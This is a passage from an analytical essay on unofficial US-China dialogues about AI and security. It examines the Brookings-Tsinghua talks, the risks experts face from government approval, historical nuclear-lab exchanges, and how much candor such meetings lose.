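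The September agreement sets up talks between governments and does not exempt private experts from secrecy rules or export controls. It may also add to their political risk, because a private American who suggests terms for an AI agreement might now contradict Bessent's position in the same month that he presents it. Before official talks existed, she had no negotiators to undercut. The risk is greatest if she mentions chip controls, because the officials who discuss AI are also negotiating over trade.

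Private experts still have plenty of work to do. The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who know most about testing AI models have little power, and those with power lack the technical knowledge. Its main American example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests leading companies' models by voluntary agreement but cannot stop a release. The National Nuclear Security Administration also has experts, but they have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024, so they can say little about those tests to Chinese visitors. The Asia Society believes that Beijing, for its part, has no body with clear authority to evaluate such risks. The Asia Society takes part in unofficial talks, so it has some interest in finding gaps that outside experts could fill, but its examples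 are persuasive.

The incident channel is well suited to unofficial help. EconoTimes notes that public statements do not say who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident, or what a government should do after a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Private experts could work through hypothetical cases and propose a threshold for reporting, which officials could reject without embarrassment.

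Chinese experts had already suggested something similar. In May 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called for communication mechanisms for AI incidents, along with technical exchanges on testing and exercises based on imagined crises. The governments agreed to an incident channel four months later. As with Shanahan's claim, the timing is consistent with influence, but the idea was common enough that officials could have got it elsewhere.

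### The autonomy dilemma

In *The Autonomy Dilemma of Track Two Diplomacy in Southeast Asia* (2000), the political scientist Herman Kraft described the main drawback of working with officials. He studied the policy institutes that hold unofficial security talks in the region. Governments listened to the institutes because they were close to officials, but that closeness also made it harder for the institutes to question government policy. An institute that kept its distance could speak freely but risked losing the audience that made its work worthwhile.

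Official involvement can affect the guest list as well as the discussion. The Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific, a large Track II network, lets officials attend in a private capacity. China joined in 1996, after the members agreed to limit how Taiwanese scholars could take part. An AI dialogue could easily face the same problem. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a Taiwanese engineer would have a lot to contribute to a session on tracking computing power, but an organizer who wants Chinese officials to attend probably cannot invite one.

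Americans face the dilemma too. Suppose a former official gets regular meetings at the Treasury because she is discreet and helpful. She may hesitate to tell Chinese colleagues that she thinks the administration is wrong to resist binding rules on AI. If they notice that she never departs from the government's position, they have less reason to talk to her, because they can hear it from Bessent. She also becomes less useful to the Treasury, because she brings back only answers to its own arguments.

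Organizers can't avoid governments altogether, because recommendations that reach no official do little good, but they can choose when to involve officials. The scientists in Beijing settled their text before they met with any officials as a group. Briefing officials after a meeting similarly keeps them out of the discussion while still giving them the result. Neither arrangement provides permission in advance, so both are less useful to someone who mainly wants protection.

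### Does approval last?

American and Chinese nuclear scientists had much stronger official approval in the 1990s than AI experts have now, but it did not save their program. In the middle of the decade, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) began technical exchanges with Chinese institutes, including the academy that designs China's warheads. The US Energy Department supervised the work. The scientists discussed how to guard and account for nuclear material and how to verify arms control agreements, and they avoided weapon design. In 1998 they demonstrated security equipment together at a nuclear research institute in Beijing.

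In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing American nuclear weapons designs. It described scientific exchanges and visits as opportunities for Chinese spies. The laboratory program ended, and Congress restricted visits to the laboratories by scientists from China and other countries it considered sensitive. The Cox Report may not have been the only cause. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that month, and China responded by suspending several kinds of talks with Washington, including those on arms control.

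Later that year, a group of Stanford scholars led by Michael May, a former director of Livermore, concluded that the Cox Report used inflammatory language and did not support some of its allegations. May had reasons to defend the laboratories, but even if his group was right, its assessment came too late to save the exchanges. The two governments eventually cooperated on nuclear security again and opened a training center in Beijing in 2016.

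The executive branch had given the scientists permission, but Congress, which had promised them nothing, attacked them. The same could happen to an AI expert who has the Treasury's approval. The comparison is imperfect because weapons laboratories hold far more dangerous secrets than think tanks do. But the laboratory scientists also had the support of a government program, which most Track II participants lack.

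Permission to attend a meeting can also cover less than the attendee thought. Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist born in Taiwan, went to conferences in Beijing in 1986 and 1988 with the laboratory's permission, before the exchange program existed. That permission did not cover his failure to report a conversation in his hotel room on the second trip, in which Chinese weapons scientists asked him about a warhead. Investigators later took an interest in that conversation. Los Alamos fired him in March 1999, and he spent nine months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to a single count of mishandling defense information. Prosecutors never charged him with giving secrets to China, and the judge apologized for how the government had treated him.

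Approval can also lapse when the official who gave it loses their position. The State Department official who helped lead the Geneva talks held a post that did not survive the change of administration. In April 2026, the White House pushed out the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had detained Liu Jianchao, the head of the Communist Party's international department, who had often met foreign visitors. His case had no known connection with AI, but a scholar who had relied on his support would have needed a new patron quickly.

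A formal decision protects participants better than an official's informal encouragement. An American who needs to share controlled technology can apply for an export licence, which stays valid after the official who signed it leaves, although the government can revoke it. American courts sometimes refuse to punish people who relied on an official's assurance that their conduct was legal, but only if that official was responsible for the law in question. A Treasury aide's encouragement would not excuse a violation of the Commerce Department's rules. Chinese participants can ask the secrecy authorities whether specific information is a state secret, but a ruling on one document does not cover the rest of the discussion, and they may not want to draw attention to themselves by asking.

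## How much candor is lost, and how do organizers describe the trade-off?

Nobody can measure how much candor is lost to these practices, because there is no record of what people decided not to say. The most useful evidence comes from the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS, which began in October 2019 and had included 14 meetings by February 2026. Both hosts have published reports on it, and several participants have publicly described how it works. These accounts focus much more on what privacy made possible than on what it excluded.

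### From memos to war games

Chris Meserole, who helped launch the dialogue at Brookings, said at the think tank's online event *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that it grew out of a worry he had around 2018. He feared that each country would rush to build military AI because it saw the other doing so, with no channel for explaining its intentions. Xiao Qian of CISS said at the same event that Brookings proposed the talks in July 2019, after a session on AI at a forum that Tsinghua hosted. The first round followed three months later.

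Before the early rounds, each team sent the other memos on how it understood a topic. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, then added simple imaginary crises, some involving nuclear weapons, to get both teams "out of our scripts". The two sides took turns writing these scenarios. When they later met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. Schneider never let a scenario reveal which country's AI had caused the accident, so nobody had to defend their own military. A retired Chinese officer could explain how a commander might misread a faulty warning without describing how Chinese commanders are trained.

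The pandemic moved the talks online. Meserole thought it helped a great deal that participants already knew each other from dinners and side conversations.

The subjects have also changed. The early rounds dealt with weapons, including how they identify targets and whether they comply with international law. By February 2025, the teams were comparing definitions of catastrophic and existential risk, according to CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025). Later rounds took up loss of control and the misuse of AI by non-state actors. CISS's *XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI and International Security"* (2026) adds biological security and keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions.

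### What the teams published and what they kept private

Meserole said the teams agreed at the start not to say much publicly about the dialogue, and published nothing about it for a few years. He thought this reduced the pressure. When they did publish, they began with general conclusions. In 2024 Brookings reported a shared understanding that AI weapons should remain under appropriate human oversight and follow the laws of war, including the rule that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants.

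Their main joint project has been a glossary. CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) says the Chinese team proposed 64 terms, the American team proposed 42, and they reached a "joint interpretation" of 25. For the first six, which included "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality", the teams compared definitions their governments had already published.

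Compiling a glossary of official definitions suits cautious participants, because a Chinese scholar is unlikely to get into trouble for quoting her own government. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined through the glossary group in 2023, said it gave the teams "conceptual meeting points" at a time when substantive dialogue had become harder. But such a glossary cannot show where an expert disagrees with her government's definition.

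Nobody appears to have published the early memos, an account of how any war game went, or a list of who objected to what. The 2024 CISS report names 17 members of the Chinese team, including two retired senior colonels, and mentions "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

### Interest without trust

David Edelman, a former American official who has taken part in the dialogue, told Brookings in July 2026 that it rests on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. He was talking about the governments, each of which can want to avoid an accidental war without believing the other's promises.

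Meserole thought the most useful early memos described the ways AI can fail. If American officials believe that China doesn't understand these failures and will deploy AI weapons carelessly, they have a reason to cut corners too, and the same is true in Beijing. The memos weakened that argument by showing that experts on both sides knew the dangers. The Americans could believe this without much trust, because a weapon that picks the wrong target also endangers the army using it. But the memos could not show whether the Chinese military had installed any safeguards, so on that question the Americans would need either trust or a way to check.

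Xiao went further than Edelman, saying the dialogue had built trust among the experts themselves. Meserole also described a "high trust" setting. These accounts are compatible, since people can trust each other to keep a confidence while distrusting each other's governments.

Santoro runs the Pacific Forum, a Honolulu institute that helped organize a similar dialogue on nuclear weapons. In *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (2022), he writes that American and Chinese experts took several years to build trust, then corrects "trust" to "rules of engagement". That may be the better description of the AI dialogue too, because people who know what their colleagues will and won't repeat can speak fairly freely even if they don't trust them in other ways.

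Trust matters more once governments start to bargain. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026), which describes other Track II meetings with Chinese experts, says that negotiating on nuclear issues is difficult without trust. Mutual interest may therefore be a better explanation for why the AI dialogue has lasted than for how it could lead to an agreement.

### Where American and Chinese accounts differ

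The hosts largely agree about what happened but judge it differently. Xiao said in January 2025 that the dialogue had met its original aims, although tension between the governments had limited its progress. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who helps run the dialogue, calls progress "jagged" and says some meetings felt as if they achieved nothing. CISS's reports on individual rounds describe no such meeting, and its report on the November 2025 round in Dubai is titled *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025).

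They also describe the glossary differently. Xiao called it a joint glossary and compared it with the list of nuclear terms that the five official nuclear powers published in 2022 after ten years of work. Brookings' web page for the January event, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, refers to "parallel glossaries". The American term seems more accurate for the later work. According to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the teams proposed 20 terms and each side then gave its own definitions of nine.

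The accounts differ most over who is responsible for the difficulties. Xiao said that more sanctions made the talks harder. In her essay in a CISS collection (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*), she asks Washington to change its mindset but makes no similar request of Beijing. Schneider said instead that the United States had published policies on military AI and that the Americans were still waiting for comparable ones from China.

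Organizers also have different ideas of success. In May 2026 Xiao hosted CISS's podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026) with two Chinese academics and Fu Hongyu of the Alibaba Research Institute. One segment is about whether Track II is "merely talking", so the organizers evidently know the criticism. The introduction suggests an answer, that keeping channels open may itself reduce risk.

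Scott Kennedy of CSIS thinks the talks can teach policy circles about the other side's red lines and how it makes decisions, in addition to the "road map" of likely reactions he described to KPBS. By his standard, participants should come away better at predicting what the other government will do. That is more specific than the podcast's standard, which a meeting can meet simply by taking place.

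His doubts about what such talks can achieve on their own deserve some weight because he is an organizer too. CSIS's *U.S.-China Scholarly Exchange* grew out of visits that he and Wang Jisi of Peking University made to each other's countries in 2022.

### Three kinds of loss

Participants in a dialogue may withhold facts or avoid voicing disagreements with their own governments, and the dialogue can also miss the views of people who never attend. Organizers cause part of each loss, but some of it would occur however they ran the meeting.

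| Loss | What organizers' practices add | What would remain in any format |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Public-source limits | Secrecy laws, export controls and employers' confidentiality rules |
| Disagreement with one's own government | Officials in the room, signed statements | Duties to report, fear of superiors |
| People | Small fixed teams, distant venues, published names | Refusals by employers and governments, personal caution |

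The law is probably the main reason participants withhold military facts. When a journalist asked the January 2025 panel how the two countries' military uses of AI differed, nobody answered at first. Schneider then said no one on the panel could speak for either military. Sun Chenghao of CISS accepts this limit. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, he argues that nuclear weapons are too sensitive for much openness in the near term, and that the two countries should build on agreed principles before attempting substantive military talks.

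Limiting discussion to public sources does more damage on topics where the law is less strict, such as how a company decides to delay a release. It also affects the two sides unequally. If the United States has published a policy on military AI and China has not, the Americans can explain theirs in detail while the Chinese have little they may discuss.

War games recover some of the lost candor. Schneider noticed that differences between the American and Chinese scenarios revealed which dangers each side feared most. Organizers who want participants to learn from each other's scenarios therefore have to accept some risk of the unintended disclosures that IAPS warns about.

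Unspoken disagreement is the hardest loss to see, but public remarks offer a few clues. At the January event, Lu Chuanying of CISS gave his personal view that current methods will not lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas. Xiao replied that some Chinese scientists strongly believe the opposite. So Chinese participants are willing to disagree about technology in front of Americans, though disagreeing with a ministry would be much riskier.

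In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) criticizes her own government, writing that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the official talks and that this lets the United States shape them. The criticism is mild, and a Chinese official could welcome it as advice on how to compete. Since she says this in print, she and her colleagues may well go further in private, but outsiders can't tell how far.

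She also argues that candor requires experts to be able to "openly disagree" without political, regulatory or reputational consequences for themselves or their institutions, and without worrying that attending will make future travel harder. No organizer can promise all of that. The Chatham House Rule may protect a researcher's reputation, but it cannot stop an official from blocking the researcher's next trip.

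The participant lists give some idea of who is missing. None of the 17 Chinese members named in 2024 was listed as working for a company that develops AI, although some unnamed members may have worked for one. On the American side, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic chaired a session in Munich the following year. Xiao said the Chinese team held its own meetings between rounds and drew on a wider pool of experts who contributed without attending every round. This arrangement brings in more knowledge, but the Americans hear it secondhand, after Chinese colleagues have decided what to pass on.

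Online meetings would let more people take part, and Xiao counts virtual platforms among the safe venues. Participants don't need travel approval, but their employers can still object, and anyone can secretly record the meeting. Meserole's account of the pandemic suggests that online meetings may also work best for people who have already met.

### When the practices work against each other

Organizers want frank discussion and want powerful people to hear it, but people can be guarded when officials are present. Nuclear talks suggest that it matters which comes first. According to Santoro, the American and Chinese experts stopped debating issues for a time and worked on vocabulary, though they never agreed on some terms. Americans tended to define "strategic stability" narrowly, as preventing nuclear crises and arms races, while the Chinese thought it covered all of foreign policy. More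 senior people joined once the discussions improved, eventually including Chinese officers who worked on nuclear weapons.

AI dialogues could also start with experts and add officials later, but the autonomy dilemma can arise even before officials join. The nuclear dialogue's two Chinese partners were affiliated with the military and the Foreign Ministry, as Santoro notes, so Chinese scholars may have been careful from the beginning.

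Organizers also have to choose between inviting people who know each other and people who have something new to say. Brookings stresses that its teams have been consistent. A regular participant can risk an indiscreet remark because she has seen how her colleagues handled earlier ones. But after years of meetings, participants can often predict what the others will say, and they may not want to spoil a friendship by calling an answer evasive. Outsiders who want to know whether the meetings are worthwhile also ask these regulars.

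Pacific Forum opened its nuclear dialogue much further. According to its *A Realistic Way Forward for the US-China Strategic Nuclear Relationship*, about 80 experts, officials, officers and observers attended the eleventh round in Beijing, along with members of the organization's young professionals program. Everyone came in a private capacity and the talks were off the record, but with so many people listening, a speaker has little reason to believe that a remark will stay private.

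The Brookings dialogue has also grown, to more than 40 participants in February 2026. Its working groups offer a compromise, since Dong Ting could get to know a few colleagues by arguing over definitions before she had to discuss war in front of everyone. An organizer could bring in company researchers the same way.

### Do Chinese participants just repeat official positions?

Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* gives sceptics some support, arguing that since Beijing's crackdown on technology companies in 2021 and 2022, few people in China "dare to say anything that conflicts with national policy". Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, cannot travel the world proposing new rules for AI the way Sam Altman of OpenAI can. If Chinese experts are this constrained, Americans might learn as much from reading government documents as from talking to them.

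The January event shows what such constraint can look like. When an audience member asked about an arms race, Lu said that China was worried about one and was restraining itself, which is close to what a government spokesman would say. The Americans made routine statements too. Schneider praised her own country's published policies on military AI, and she was the one who suggested that both teams needed help getting away from such statements. People speaking in front of journalists tend to defend their country, so the event is weak evidence of what the participants tell each other at dinner.

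*Managing the Sino-American AI Race* also reports that Chinese experts and regulators constantly argue with each other in private, and it expects unofficial talks to achieve more than official ones. American participants say they have heard some of this franker talk. Jack Shanahan, the retired general, told KPBS that Chinese participants now admit they are behind in some areas of AI. Edelman was struck to hear from Beijing that the technology is moving too fast for the Chinese government to keep up.

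These remarks are more interesting than recited policy, but neither clearly goes against Beijing's interests. If China sees itself as the underdog, it has a good argument against American chip controls. A government might be happy for its experts to make such admissions, and an American hearing them for the first time would find it hard to tell whether the expert was being candid or delivering an official message.

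Kennedy's idea of a road map suggests that even a participant who never leaves the official position can show which parts of it matter. If he repeats one sentence about export controls but spends an hour on whether a cyberattack could look like an act of war, his American colleagues learn something about priorities, which they can later check against what his government does.

### Is dialogue itself a concession?

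Some sceptics worry more about what the United States has to give up to hear from Chinese participants than about what those participants say. Xiao inadvertently supports their case by suggesting that new sanctions or technology restrictions be avoided just before a meeting, to make the official talks easier. An American who favors chip controls would call that a concession to get China to attend, and if meetings were frequent enough, there might never be a good time for a new restriction.

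She was writing about official talks. MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid the problem there by keeping export controls and access to American models off the agenda. The Brookings dialogue suggests that unofficial talks do not need such a concession. The Chinese team complained about sanctions but still met the Americans in Munich in February 2025, a month after Washington put Zhipu on the Entity List, and twice more over the following year.

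Edelman adds that governments have "total deniability" about what comes out of a Track II meeting and can reject its ideas. He compares this with United Nations expert groups on cybersecurity, whose conclusions governments may adopt or ignore. He says officials don't have time for 100 hours of discussion on one subject, so they rely on outsiders to explore it. Deniability is a good answer to the fear that private experts will commit their country to something, but it does not protect the experts themselves.

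On the Chinese side, many experts regard America's approach to AI talks as dishonest, or as an attempt to lock China into second place, according to Project Syndicate. They see the dangers of AI as distant and the damage from export controls as immediate. A Chinese participant who agrees that developers should slow down may therefore also appear to have made a concession. In September 2026, American companies called for a global slowdown, an idea that KPBS reported was poorly received in China.

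### How good is the evidence?

Almost everything the public knows about candor in these meetings comes from people who run them or choose to attend. Hass moderated the January 2025 event and interviewed Edelman, while Xiao hosted the Tsinghua podcast. Andrew Forrest, a funder, also spoke at the January event and said he was proud of the teams. This doesn't make their accounts false, but people who found the talks useless have probably stopped going, and those who were too frightened to attend have not explained why.

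Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Hass had no reason to invent meetings that made no progress, and Xiao would presumably have preferred to report that his had achieved more. The claims about trust are weaker, because a participant may mistake his colleagues' politeness for openness.

Earlier nuclear talks have produced more careful assessments, though most have a similar problem. Santoro and Gromoll (2020) reviewed the Pacific Forum series in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, but both had attended many rounds, and Santoro had helped organize them. In *Taking Stock*, Roberts and Yao wrote separate American and Chinese assessments of the nuclear talks, so readers can see disagreements that a joint review might play down.

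In 2014, as part of an assessment that Congress had ordered, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the US government, examined whether unofficial talks had improved American understanding of China's nuclear forces, including their doctrine and readiness. That question is more useful than whether participants felt a discussion was frank, because analysts can compare what participants heard with other information about those forces.

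Historians can sometimes learn more once archives open. For *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Soviet records and interviews to study contacts between scientists during the Cold War, including those at Pugwash. He concluded that these contacts helped persuade Soviet leaders to accept limits on nuclear testing and missile defenses. A similar study of the AI dialogues would need Chinese government files, which are unlikely to become available soon.

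Surveys offer a quicker method. In a 2005 study by Deepak Malhotra and Sumanasiri Liyanage, young Sri Lankans who had attended a four-day peace workshop with members of other ethnic groups showed more empathy toward those groups a year later than similar young people who had not attended. The study measured empathy rather than candor, and students have less to lose than a Chinese professor or a retired general. But it compared people who went with people who didn't, which no published study of an AI dialogue seems to have done. An outside researcher could survey participants anonymously after each round about what kinds of things they had held back, and ask people who declined the invitation why.
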